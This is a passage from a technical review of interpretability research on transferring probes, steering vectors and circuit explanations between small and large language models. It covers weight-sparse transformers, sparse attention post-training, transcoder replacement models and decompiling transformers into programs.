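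A middle option would be to transfer compact weight updates such as LoRA adapters. Chen and colleagues suggest that stitches could do this because the updates are linear, but they haven't tested the idea.

### Choices in practice

Transferring a probe or vector first requires choosing a pair of layers. Matching layers at a similar relative depth is a reasonable start, and SVCCA can refine the choice with little computation, but the best pair for a particular purpose can be quite different. Bonás and colleagues chose the layer in each model where a probe best predicted unsafe calls, which paired layer 26 of 32 in the small Llama with layer 78 of 80 in the large one. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) proposes learning which layers correspond, so that one layer can match several.

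A low error in predicting activations doesn't guarantee a large effect on behaviour. In *PRISM*, the normalised error of the map was 0.60 for Llama and 0.25 for Ministral, yet the transferred direction had a much larger effect in Llama. It is therefore better to compare candidate layers on the task itself, using examples set aside for that purpose.

The anchor data (the text used to fit the map) should resemble the text on which the probe or vector will be used. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text like their training data, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. For a chat model, the anchors should include complete chat prompts with their special tokens. Sentences make better anchors than lists of words. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' activations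 align best on natural sentences and considerably less well on word lists or made-up words.

Adding a small amount of relevant text to the anchors, the examples used to fit a map, can improve transfer. Gorbett and Jana fitted maps between embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, using only Wikipedia articles and film reviews. When they applied the target model's news classifier to the mapped vectors, accuracy was 71–86%, compared with 92–93% for the target's own vectors. Adding 128 news articles to the anchors raised accuracy on the mapped vectors to 88–89%. However, if the anchors include the examples that define the behaviour, the map may learn the behaviour from them. Such a transfer can still be useful, but it is weaker evidence that the two models already represented the behaviour in the same way.

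An affine map is usually the better first choice. It translates a steering vector v into one fixed vector, which can be computed in advance and added to the large model's activations without running the small model. With a nonlinear map F, the translation is F(x + v) − F(x), which depends on the small model's current activation x and so may differ at every token. The formula for transferring an SAE also fails when the map is nonlinear. A nonlinear map may fit better, as Oozeer and others found, but the earlier warning about flexible maps applies to it.

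Finally, one should fit the same probe or vector directly in the large model and compare it with the transferred one. For a single steering vector, direct fitting often takes less computation than the transfer. Bello and colleagues derived their refusal vector from 256 prompts, while their map required running both models on ten million tokens. *PRISM* used far fewer anchors, but still required access to the large model to fit the map and choose the strength. Transfer makes more sense when one map can transfer many probes and vectors, when the large model produces too few examples of the behaviour to find a direction, or when the object takes as much computation to train as an SAE. The comparison should match the two vectors on strength or side effects, since the *PRISM* results for Ministral reversed when the strengths were equal. It should also include a random direction, to show how much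 of the change any disturbance of that size would cause.

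## Explaining a large model through a smaller or simpler one

A transferred probe or steering vector detects or changes one thing in the large model. Transferring an explanation is more ambitious, because the researcher hopes to learn how the large model works by studying a smaller or simpler one. One proposal is to convert the large model into a simpler form. Another is to find a small model that does a task in the same way and interpret that instead. Researchers could also build a small network they already understand into a larger one before training.

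### Martian's model mapping

Martian sells a model router, which sends each request to the language model that should answer it best for the price. When the company announced $9 million in funding in November 2023, it presented the router as the first product of a method called model mapping. According to the description in AIwire (2023), the method uncovers the mechanisms that make language models work. SiliconANGLE (2023) gives the example of converting a model from matrices of numbers into programs that people can read.

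Martian's blog post *Model Mapping* proposes building these conversions with functors, a type of map from category theory. Engineers could then check the resulting program with ordinary software tools. Martian chose category theory, according to its *Scaling AI Interpretability*, because it describes things by their relations to one another rather than their internal details. Software might therefore do work that researchers now do by inspecting networks by hand.

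The argument has four premises:

1. The facts that matter about a model are relations among its inputs, internal states and outputs.
2. A simpler object, such as a readable program, can have the same relations.
3. Software can find the map from a large model to that object.
4. Nothing that the map discards affects the answer to the engineer's question.

If all four are true, whatever an engineer verifies about the program also holds for the model.

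A category, as *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (2023) defines it, consists of objects and arrows between them. In a network, the objects could be the sets of possible activations at each layer, and the arrows could be the calculations that lead from one layer to the next. A functor F translates objects into objects and arrows into arrows, and it has to respect sequences. If f comes first and g second, then

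F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f)

which means that translating the combined step gives the same result as translating each step and then combining them.

For example, suppose a network adds 3 to a whole number and then doubles the result, and we only want to know whether numbers are odd or even. The functor turns "add 3" into "switch between odd and even", and "double" into "make even". Starting from 4, the network computes 7 and then 14. The simplified version goes from even to odd to even, which matches. Halving even numbers would have no translation, because 4 becomes 2 but 6 becomes 3, so knowing that a number is even doesn't determine whether half of it is odd or even.

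A functor can easily satisfy this rule for every sequence of steps and still explain nothing, for example by mapping every object to a single point and every step to "do nothing". Using functors therefore doesn't guarantee that a map keeps the relations that matter. Someone has to choose those relations and measure what the map loses.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a separate project from Martian's, offer a way to do this. They require an explanation to be detailed enough to rebuild each part of the network to within a tolerance ε:

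d(f, R(E(f))) ≤ ε

Here f is the function the part computes, E(f) is its explanation, R rebuilds a function from the explanation, and d measures the difference between the two functions. In the example, one might rebuild "switch between odd and even" as "add 1". The rebuilt function turns 4 into 5, while the original step gives 7. The error is 2 if d compares the numbers themselves and zero if it compares only whether they are odd or even. Among the explanations that meet the tolerance, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They describe faithfulness as the amount of extra information needed to correct the explanation, so their framework measures what the map leaves out.

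Even if each part's error is within tolerance, the whole network's error may not be. The error of 2 becomes 4 after the doubling step, and a network with many layers could amplify small errors much more.

Martian has presented converting models to programs as a goal. An early version of its homepage lists this among the applications in development, and in an interview with Cerebral Valley the founders said their research would ultimately let them turn transformers into transparent code. A later version mentions simplified representations that keep information about performance, accuracy and ethical behaviour. These are properties of a model's outputs, so a representation could keep that information without following the model's internal steps.

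The router isn't evidence for the larger claim either. Martian says it can predict how well a model will perform on a request without running the model. A classifier trained on each model's past successes and failures could do this too, with no information about how the models work.

Martian later announced a $1 million prize for interpretability research, focused on models that write code. In its call for proposals, the company asks for ways to transfer findings between models automatically, such as by locating the counterpart of the Mary and John circuit in a larger model. It also asks for studies of how well findings from toy models predict the behaviour of realistic ones. It suggests building interpretable analogue models that would track a powerful system's safety-relevant behaviour and could help regulators oversee that system.

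The call is more cautious than the earlier posts. It names category theory as one of several foundations the company is exploring, along with kernel methods, differential geometry and random matrix theory, and it treats as unsolved when two explanations count as the same. *Scaling AI Interpretability* used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as an example of successful mapping. The call cites evidence that different SAEs divide up the same activations differently, and a Google DeepMind result that found SAEs worse than a linear probe at a safety-relevant classification task.

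### Interpreting the small model instead

The argument for studying a small model runs as follows:

1. The small and the large model use the same algorithm on some task.
2. Researchers can establish this with less work than it would take to interpret the large model.
3. The small model is easier to interpret.

It would then make sense to interpret the small model and apply the result to the large one, for that task only. Sun and Toneva call the relation in the first premise "interpretive equivalence". They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

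Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only which algorithm the large model uses, not which of its heads carry out each step. Anyone who wants to monitor or edit the mechanism still has to find it in the large model.

Sun and Toneva's algorithm, Congruity, tests for equivalence without interpreting either model. It relies on making variants of each model that should still do the task the same way.

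1. In each model, identify components that don't affect performance on the task.
2. Create variants by altering only those components. For the Mary and John sentences, Sun and Toneva replaced the outputs of unused attention heads with their outputs on a sentence in which the names had changed places.
3. Take two variants of model A and one of model B, and run all three on the same inputs. Measure the distance between two variants by how badly a linear map predicts the activations of one from those of the other, in both directions.
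4. Score 1 if the first variant of A is at least as close to the other variant of A as it is to the variant of B. Otherwise score 0.
5. Do the same with the roles of A and B reversed.
6. Repeat this n times, add up the scores to get s, and calculate 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models use the same algorithm, a variant of A should be as likely to be closer to a variant of B as to another variant of A. About half of the 2n comparisons then score 1, so s is about n and congruity is about 1. If the algorithms differ, variants of the same model are always closer to each other than to variants of the other model, so s is 2n and congruity is 0. With ten rounds, for example, there are 20 comparisons. If 12 score 1, congruity is 1 − |1.2 − 1| = 0.8, and if 19 do, it is 0.1.

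A weakness of the formula is that opposite results can cancel. If all ten comparisons for A score 1 and all ten for B score 0, s is 10 and congruity is a perfect 1. This could happen if A's variants were almost identical and B's were scattered widely around them. Researchers should therefore report the two counts separately.

The result also depends on how the researchers make the variants. If the alterations barely change the activations, a model's own variants will always be closest, and even two models with the same algorithm will score near zero. Very large alterations can hide a real difference. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the choice of alterations determines the level of detail at which Congruity compares algorithms.

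They also prove bounds that connect activations to interpretations. Let D be the distance between two interpretations, d the distance between the models' activations, and κ₁ and κ₂ the spread among the implementations of each interpretation. Then, under certain assumptions,

D ≥ (d − e) / (λ + 1)

D ≤ d + κ₁ + κ₂ + e′

where e and e′ collect approximation errors and differences in output, and λ measures how strongly a change in a circuit can affect the activations. A large enough d therefore proves that the interpretations differ. A small d proves much less. With d = 0.1, κ₁ = κ₂ = 0.5 and no errors, D could still be as high as 1.1. Similar activations are thus weaker evidence for a shared algorithm than very different activations are against one.

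### How well the test works

Sun and Toneva calibrated Congruity on the six list-checking algorithms described earlier. One sorts the list and checks that odd and even numbers alternate, which works because sorting puts a repeated number next to its copy. Another replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and looks for duplicates.

The 100 implementations of each algorithm had between 2 and 6 layers, 2 and 8 attention heads, and widths from 32 to 2,048, yet congruity was high between implementations of the same algorithm. Congruity can therefore be used to detect a shared algorithm across different architectures, at least in models that researchers built to follow a known algorithm. The averages given earlier, 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, are also congruity values. The value of 0.43 shows that models can be partly similar,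 so researchers have to decide how much congruity is enough to count two models as the same.

Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 models with models from Pythia, EleutherAI's family of models of many sizes, all trained on the same data. They made ten variants of each model and ran them on 200 sentences of the Mary and John type. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B counted as equivalent, and Sun and Toneva conclude that interpreting the smaller one would be enough for this task.

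But the experiment doesn't show that this route saves work. Sun and Toneva chose which heads to alter using circuits that other researchers had already found in these models, including the large ones. They reply that Congruity doesn't need a full circuit, only a list of components that are individually unimportant, and that existing methods can find these in a fixed number of passes through the model, whatever its size. That would take much less work, but the experiment didn't test it. It is also risky, because components that are individually unimportant can matter together. The backup heads in GPT-2 small, for instance, do little until the main heads fail. Researchers should therefore run each variant on the task to confirm that it still performs normally.

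The comparison also can't separate the effect of a shared algorithm from that of a shared model family. The Pythia models share their training data and much of their design, and differ from GPT-2 in both. A measure that only detected which family a model came from would give the same pattern of high values within families and low values between them. A more convincing test would include two models from one family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same one.

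In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's circuit for naming parts of speech with the model's activations when predicting the next token in ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens, although general text prediction involves far more than grammar. As they had expected, it was higher for closing brackets and for punctuation that ends a sentence. This suggests that a value near 0.5 means little without such a comparison.

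### Whether circuits recur across scale

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests comparing two circuits by what their components do, where they are in the network, when they develop in training, how they connect to other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. Carrying an algorithm from a small model to a large one requires the functions and connections to match, but not the positions.

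Trott examined when and in which layer heads that attend to the previous token appear, using nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared after roughly two billion tokens of training at every size, somewhat earlier and more strongly in the larger models. Their layer varied considerably more than their timing.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found every type of component from GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 medium, but one type worked differently. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the scores of all the names they attend to, which Wang and colleagues had interpreted as hedging against a serious mistake. The corresponding head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the repeated name and lowers its score, which helps the model answer correctly.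 This head had the largest direct effect on the output of any head in the larger model's circuit. Someone who relied on GPT-2 small to explain GPT-2 medium would have got most of the algorithm right but misunderstood this head.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They broke the Mary and John algorithm into three steps and measured how much of the relevant effect each step explained. In all the models with at least 160 million parameters, each step generally explained more than 50%, and the step performed by the heads that produce the final answer generally explained more than 70%.

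Unlike the larger models' circuits, Pythia-160M's has no heads that specialise in detecting duplicate tokens. Congruity still classes Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B as equivalent, so it either did not detect this difference or compared the models at a coarser level. Pythia's circuits contain heads that lower the score of the wrong name, as GPT-2 medium's does. In this respect GPT-2 medium resembles Pythia more than it resembles GPT-2 small, so whether the models fall into two groups depends on which details one compares.

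Larger models generally use more components for the same task. In Tigges and colleagues' data, the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the share of connections in the circuit falls from 29–32% in Pythia-70M to about 3% in Pythia-1.4B. Both findings can be true because the total number of connections grows much faster than the number of components. The larger model's circuits also left more of its behaviour unexplained, with a KL divergence from the full model's output distribution of 0.51 to 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.27 for the smaller model.

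Results from other families are less encouraging. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, looked for the most important head for the Mary and John task in three Qwen2.5 models. It was in layer 23 of the model with 0.5 billion parameters, but in layer 0 of those with 1.5 and 7 billion. This suggests that a mechanism's location can change abruptly between model sizes within a family. But several attention heads in these models share keys and values, so removing one shared unit from the 1.5-billion-parameter model disables six heads. Damage in layer 0 also destroyed factual recall in both larger models, so this layer may do basic processing that many tasks need.

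*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic were 52% to 82% similar in structure across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found differences between architectures with about one billion parameters. If these differences persist in the largest models, each model would need its own analysis, although models of the same general type might share some building blocks.

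Comparisons between the circuits of small and large models are uncertain because the results depend on the method used to find the circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), two methods applied to the same model and task gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. One of these methods gave circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. A low overlap between a small and a large model could therefore be an effect of the method, and so could a high one, if the method selects some of the same components for almost any task. Intervention experiments like those of Merullo and Tigges are better evidence, and they support the claim that models in the same family use broadly the same algorithm for a few simple tasks.

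### Building an understood network into a larger one

Researchers could place a small network they understand inside a larger one before training, instead of looking for a match afterwards. They would then train the larger network in the hope that it builds on the small one. Their explanation remains useful only if the small network keeps computing the same thing and the rest of the model uses the result.

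The function-preserving expansions described earlier can put a small network inside a larger one without changing the small network's outputs, but this guarantee ends when the larger network starts training. Even during ordinary training, the heads that perform a task can change. Tigges and colleagues found a head in Pythia-160M that began to copy names after 4 billion tokens and stopped after 30 billion, while the model's performance stayed stable because other heads took over.

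A stricter design keeps the small network fixed. If s stands for its activations and r for those of the added parts, each layer computes

s′ = A(s)

r′ = B(s, r)

Training changes B but not A, and A never reads r, so the small network's activations stay exactly the same for every input, however long training lasts. The added parts can still read s. Normalisation must be separate for s and r, because a shared RMSNorm would divide s by a number that depends on r.

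This design can't force the larger model to rely on s. Suppose the correct output is s and the model computes us + vr, where r comes from the added parts. Suppose also that those parts have learned to compute the same quantity themselves, but at twice the scale, so that r = 2s. If u and v both start at zero, gradient descent raises v twice as fast as u and settles at u = 0.2 and v = 0.4. The output is then 0.2s + 0.8s, and only a fifth of it comes from the network that the researchers understand.

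In practice, s has an early advantage because it is available from the first step, while the added parts have to learn r. But a larger model may eventually learn a better version of s and ignore the original. Researchers can check whether the model still uses s by replacing its value on one input with its value from another and measuring how much the output changes. They could also force the model to use s by making it the added parts' only source of information about the input, but then the model could never learn to use information that the small network fails to pass on.

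Choosing the small network is another difficulty. Researchers know exactly what algorithm a compiled transformer uses, such as one made with Tracr. But Sun and Toneva note that compiled transformers often have more layers than they need and are much wider than trained ones. They also note that compressing them largely fails to preserve the original program's steps. Trained networks are more compact, but researchers fully understand very few of them. Even the circuit in GPT-2 small covers only one type of sentence.

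### Abilities that only the large model has

The main objection to all of these proposals is that people want to understand large models largely because they can do things small ones can't. If a small model can't do a task, it has no algorithm for the task to interpret. Sun and Toneva's theory reflects this by assuming that the two models' outputs on the task differ by a limited amount. Building a small network into the large one doesn't solve the problem, because a new ability would develop mostly outside the small network. Converting the large model directly at least starts from a network that has the ability, but a simple target may lack the capacity for it.

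Tigges and colleagues had to use tasks easy enough for small models. They think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends.

A large model may also process easy cases differently from hard ones. Venkatesh tested how many heads have to be removed from Pythia-6.9B before its accuracy on factual questions falls by 80%. Removing 4 heads was enough for the 357 facts the model knew, but it took 93 for the 84 facts that the two smaller Pythia models also knew. A researcher who studied only the shared facts would conclude that the model's recall is spread over many heads and miss the few heads that most of its additional knowledge depends on.

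Some abilities may not be visible in any single pass through the network. Martian points out in its call for proposals that a reasoning model's method can be spread over many generated tokens. Two models could match on every individual step researchers test and still differ in how they plan, check their work or use tools.

One reply is to work task by task, and to look for steps in new abilities that are already known from other tasks. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 medium a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one of them. They couldn't study this task in GPT-2 small, which did poorly on it. But 25 of the 32 most important heads in GPT-2 medium were the same ones it used for the Mary and John sentences. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy an answer from earlier in the text.

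GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of the colours right. In the Mary and John task, certain heads signal which name the copying heads should ignore, but in the colour task they gave no useful signal. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more as it does with names, accuracy rose to 93.7%. An explanation that began in GPT-2 small thus helped predict how to repair a failure on a task that GPT-2 small couldn't do well. But it didn't include the heads that GPT-2 medium used to collect information about which object the question concerns, and the researchers had to discover those in the larger model.

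Another reply is to measure what the small model's explanation leaves out. An overall average is a poor way to do this. Suppose a large model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, a small model answers 700 of those 900 correctly, and both give the same wrong answers to the other 100. A perfect explanation of the small model would predict the large model's answers to 800 questions, or 80%, but to none of the 200 that only the large model gets right. Researchers should report those 200 separately and run their interventions on them too. If the explanation fails there, they have to study the large model directly or convert it into something easier to read.

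## Converting a network into a sparser network or a program

Most attempts to convert a model directly into something easier to read have aimed for either a network with far fewer connections or a program. Conversion to a sparse network has worked on larger models. Researchers have so far converted only small networks into programs, but a good program describes what the network does with inputs of any length.

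### Training with mostly zero weights

A neuron in GPT-2 small reads from and writes to all 768 entries of the residual stream, so even a circuit with few neurons has thousands of connections to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2025) describes transformers in which each neuron has only a few connections, because most of the weights are set to zero during training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

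After each training update, the procedure keeps the weights that are largest in magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a tiny matrix is allowed two nonzero weights and an update gives (0.70, −0.03, 0.02, 0.01). The matrix becomes (0.70, −0.03, 0, 0). The zeroed weights still receive updates, so if the next update gives (0.69, −0.01, 0.02, 0), the procedure keeps the third weight instead of the second. Training starts with a dense model and gradually lowers the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of the run. The models also set three quarters of the activations to zero in most parts of the network.

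Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that achieves a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right answer) when every other node is fixed at its average activation. A node is one neuron, one entry of a query, key or value, or one point where a layer reads or writes a single entry of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes in the circuit, and the circuit's size is its number of edges.

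By this measure, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predict code equally well. Part of the difference follows from the definition, because the search can remove only nodes, so every edge between the remaining nodes counts, even if it is too weak to matter. In a dense model, five neurons that read from five entries and write to five others have 50 edges. But in the reverse test, ablating only a sparse circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task.

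### The string-closing circuit

The circuit that closes strings is small enough to describe completely. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

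Suppose, for illustration, that the opening quotation mark gets an attention score of 5 and ten other tokens each get zero. The mark then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or about 94%, of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Gao and colleagues checked each node's role by patching activations, and spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted by hand. The explanation covers only this task. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

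Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One of its heads spreads its attention evenly, so it computes the average of an "open bracket" signal over the text. For example, two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate nested lists from flat ones. But in a nested list of 40 tokens the average is 0.05, so the model should mistake the list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the model does make this mistake on long lists, and so do dense models of similar ability. The circuit thus helped predict a failure in dense models, although they could be failing for a different reason.

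The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they doubt that such models will ever be nearly as efficient as dense ones. Barez and colleagues also list unstable training as a limitation.

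### Bridges to an existing dense model

Analysing a sparse model trained from scratch does not explain an existing dense model, so Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside the dense one and connect the two with bridges. A bridge sits before each attention part and each MLP, so a four-layer model has eight. Each bridge has an encoder f, which translates dense activations into sparse ones, and a decoder g, which translates them back. The decoder is a linear map. The encoder is a linear map followed by a step that sets all but the largest entries to zero, so a bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's own activations.

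Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the dense and sparse activations at bridge i, and let y be the dense model's output distribution. The loss has four parts:

| Part of the loss | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Next-token loss | How well the sparse model predicts text |
| NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ) | How far each translated activation is from the real one, as a normalised squared error |
| KL(y ‖ output of the dense-to-sparse hybrid) | Whether the sparse model can finish a calculation that the dense model began |
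| KL(y ‖ output of the sparse-to-dense hybrid) | Whether the dense model can finish a calculation that the sparse model began |

The last three parts are sums over all the bridges. A dense-to-sparse hybrid runs the dense model up to bridge i, encodes its activations, and runs the rest of the sparse model on the result. A sparse-to-dense hybrid does the reverse, using the decoder.

The hybrids are necessary because the squared error can be small even when the decoder makes an important mistake. Suppose the dense activation is (100, 1) and only the second entry affects the answer. A decoder that returns (100, 0) has a normalised error of only 1/10,001, but it has lost the entry that determines the answer. The hybrid's output would be wrong, and the KL term would penalise it.

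Ideally, training would cover every mixture of the dense and sparse models. With eight parts, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose the dense or sparse version of each, and only 14 of them switch between models exactly once. The loss covers these 14 but not the mixtures that switch more than once.

Unlike with stitches, training a bridge also changes the sparse model itself to fit the dense one. A good translation is therefore not evidence that the two models would have developed similar activations independently. This matters little if the aim is to build a readable substitute for a particular dense model, but the substitute still needs testing.

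Gao and colleagues tested bridges by using a single node of the sparse model to steer the dense one. If the node's activation is a for the actual prompt and a′ for a contrasting prompt, and w is the row of the decoder that belongs to that node, they add

α r (a′ − a) w

to the dense model's activations. Here α is a strength between 0 and 1, and r corrects for a difference in scale between the two residual streams. For example, if a node that represents the type of quotation mark is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, w is (0.3, −0.1) and r is 1, the change at full strength is −2 × (0.3, −0.1) = (−0.6, 0.2).

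When a four-layer dense model processed a string that opened with a double quotation mark, adding this kind of change steeply increased the probability of a closing single quotation mark. The second experiment used a node that is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which end in a colon. Steering this node on the line "return True" made the dense model more likely to write a colon instead of starting a new line, but the effect was weaker than in the first experiment.

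These experiments, which Gao and colleagues call preliminary, cover two tasks in one small dense model, with nodes chosen by hand. They show that a readable part of the sparse model corresponds to a direction that the dense model responds to, but not that the dense model computes its answer by the same steps. Showing that would require carrying over interventions on every node in the circuit to the dense model and comparing the effects, as in causal abstraction.

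Gao and colleagues suggest two ways forward. One is to train interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for the same circuit patterns in larger models. The other is to bridge a frontier model on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than covering everything the model does.

### Making attention sparse in an existing model

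Another approach changes the dense model itself. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further train a trained transformer so that each attention head connects far fewer pairs of tokens. They place a gate on every possible connection. The gate between tokens i and j opens with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where q and k are the usual query and key and σ here is the logistic function. A closed gate sets that connection's attention weight to exactly zero.

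Suppose a head gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three tokens with values of 1, 5 and −3. Its output is 0.7 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 1.4. If the gates for the second and third tokens close, the output falls to 0.7, and the rest of the model has to adapt. Training therefore minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss on ordinary text below a limit τ:

expected open gates + λ(loss − τ)

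The multiplier λ rises when the loss is above the limit and falls when it is below, so the pressure towards sparsity increases only while the loss is below the limit.

For GPT-2, the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50, and the heads used on average only 0.22% of their possible connections, or fewer than ten per head in a passage of 64 tokens. For OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, and 0.44% of the connections remained. The method takes fairly little compute. Training on a single graphics processor took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo.

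The sparse models also had smaller circuits. On a task that requires copying a sequence of letters, Draye and colleagues needed 61 attention heads to account for 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right answer, but only 9 in the sparse version. Across all their tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

Draye and colleagues want training to reorganise the dense model's circuit rather than preserve it, because they regard it as needlessly spread out. In GPT-2, the most important heads for a task overlapped by 40% to 50% before and after training, while two random selections of 20 of the model's 144 heads would overlap by about 14%. Individual connections overlapped by only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads.

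An explanation of the sparse model is therefore a poor guide to how the original worked. This does not matter if a developer releases the sparse model in place of the original, because the explanation then describes the model people use. Draye and colleagues report that the sparse OLMo largely keeps the original's benchmark scores. In a preliminary test on longer texts, a sparse version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters retrieved hidden facts about as often as a dense version. The sparse model would still need the same tests as any other converted copy.

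### Replacement models built from transcoders

In a replacement model, transcoders replace the original MLPs. A transcoder can do an MLP's job because it predicts the MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features. A sparse autoencoder instead reconstructs the activations it receives.

The best-known version is the cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen and others at Anthropic published in 2025. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If z are the features and m̂ is the predicted MLP output, then

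z_l = ReLU(E_l h_l + e_l)

m̂_k = Σ_{l≤k} D_{l→k} z_l + b_k

where h_l is the input to the MLP in layer l, the E's and D's are learned matrices, and e and b are offsets. As Draye and colleagues explain, without these links a concept that appears in several layers would need a separate feature in each, and the resulting graph would be full of duplicates.

The prediction m̂ differs from the true output m, and the errors accumulate over the layers. Without correction, Anthropic's replacement gave the same most likely token as the original in only about half of cases. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and others therefore calculate the difference m − m̂ at each layer and token and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original. The corrected replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.

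The error term guarantees that the replacement's output matches the original's, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. Suppose an MLP outputs 7 and two features contribute 4 and 2, leaving an error term of 1. If a researcher ablates the first feature, the replacement gives 2 + 1 = 3. The real MLP may respond differently to the corresponding change, because the error could change too. Researchers therefore have to make the change in the original model and check whether its behaviour changes as the replacement predicts.

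In the graph of which features influence which, each error is a node with effects but no causes. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that passes through features instead of errors. Draye and colleagues obtained a score of 0.82 for one prompt in GPT-2, so about 18% of the influence remained unexplained.

These graphs also don't fully explain attention. A graph may show that features for "large" make the model answer "small" to "The opposite of 'large' is", but because the attention patterns are fixed, it doesn't show which heads carry the information or why they attend where they do. More than 40 heads shared this connection in ordinary GPT-2, compared with five after sparse post-training. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) tries a different way of explaining attention, training transcoders for the queries, keys and values as well, so that features replace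 every attention part and MLP in GPT-2.

Gao and colleagues object that circuits built from learned features may reflect the researchers' choice of features as well as the model's mechanism. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team describes moving away from fully decomposing models into parts and towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

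### Networks that are easy to turn into programs

The earliest recent methods for turning transformers into programs avoid the difficulty by restricting the network before training. In 2023, Friedman and others introduced Transformer Programs, a method that trains a modified transformer whose attention and internal variables take only discrete values. Each head then corresponds to a simple rule, and a converter can write the whole network out as Python code. The method can't convert a model that has already been trained in the usual way.

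MIPS, which Michaud and others published in 2024, starts from ordinary recurrent networks. It first looks for a way to describe the network's internal state with whole numbers or bits, which turns the network into a machine that steps between a limited number of states. It then searches for short formulas that reproduce the steps and writes them as Python. For example, a network that outputs whether its input so far contains an odd number of ones might store the answer as a state near −0.8 or +0.8. Relabelling these values as 0 and 1 gives the rule "new state = old state XOR input". MIPS converted 32 of 62 networks, each trained on a different simple task. The method depends on finding a discrete description of the state, which language models may not have.

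Compilers such as Tracr provide test cases with known answers. A researcher can compile a program into weights, run a decompiler on them, and check whether it recovers the original program. Several groups have built decompilers for Tracr's networks. A decompiler that works on these networks may still fail on trained ones, whose weights are much less tidy.

### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

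In February 2026, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, presented a method for small transformers trained in the standard way. This is much closer to what Martian proposed, although on a far smaller scale. Their language, D-RASP, has four main operations:

| Operation | Part of the transformer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Queries and keys | Scores how relevant each earlier position is |
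| Aggregate | Attention output | Averages a variable over earlier positions, using those scores |
| Element-wise operation | MLP | Applies a function at each position separately |
| Project | Output layer | Turns a variable into logits |

Every program starts with two variables, which record the token at each position and the position's number.

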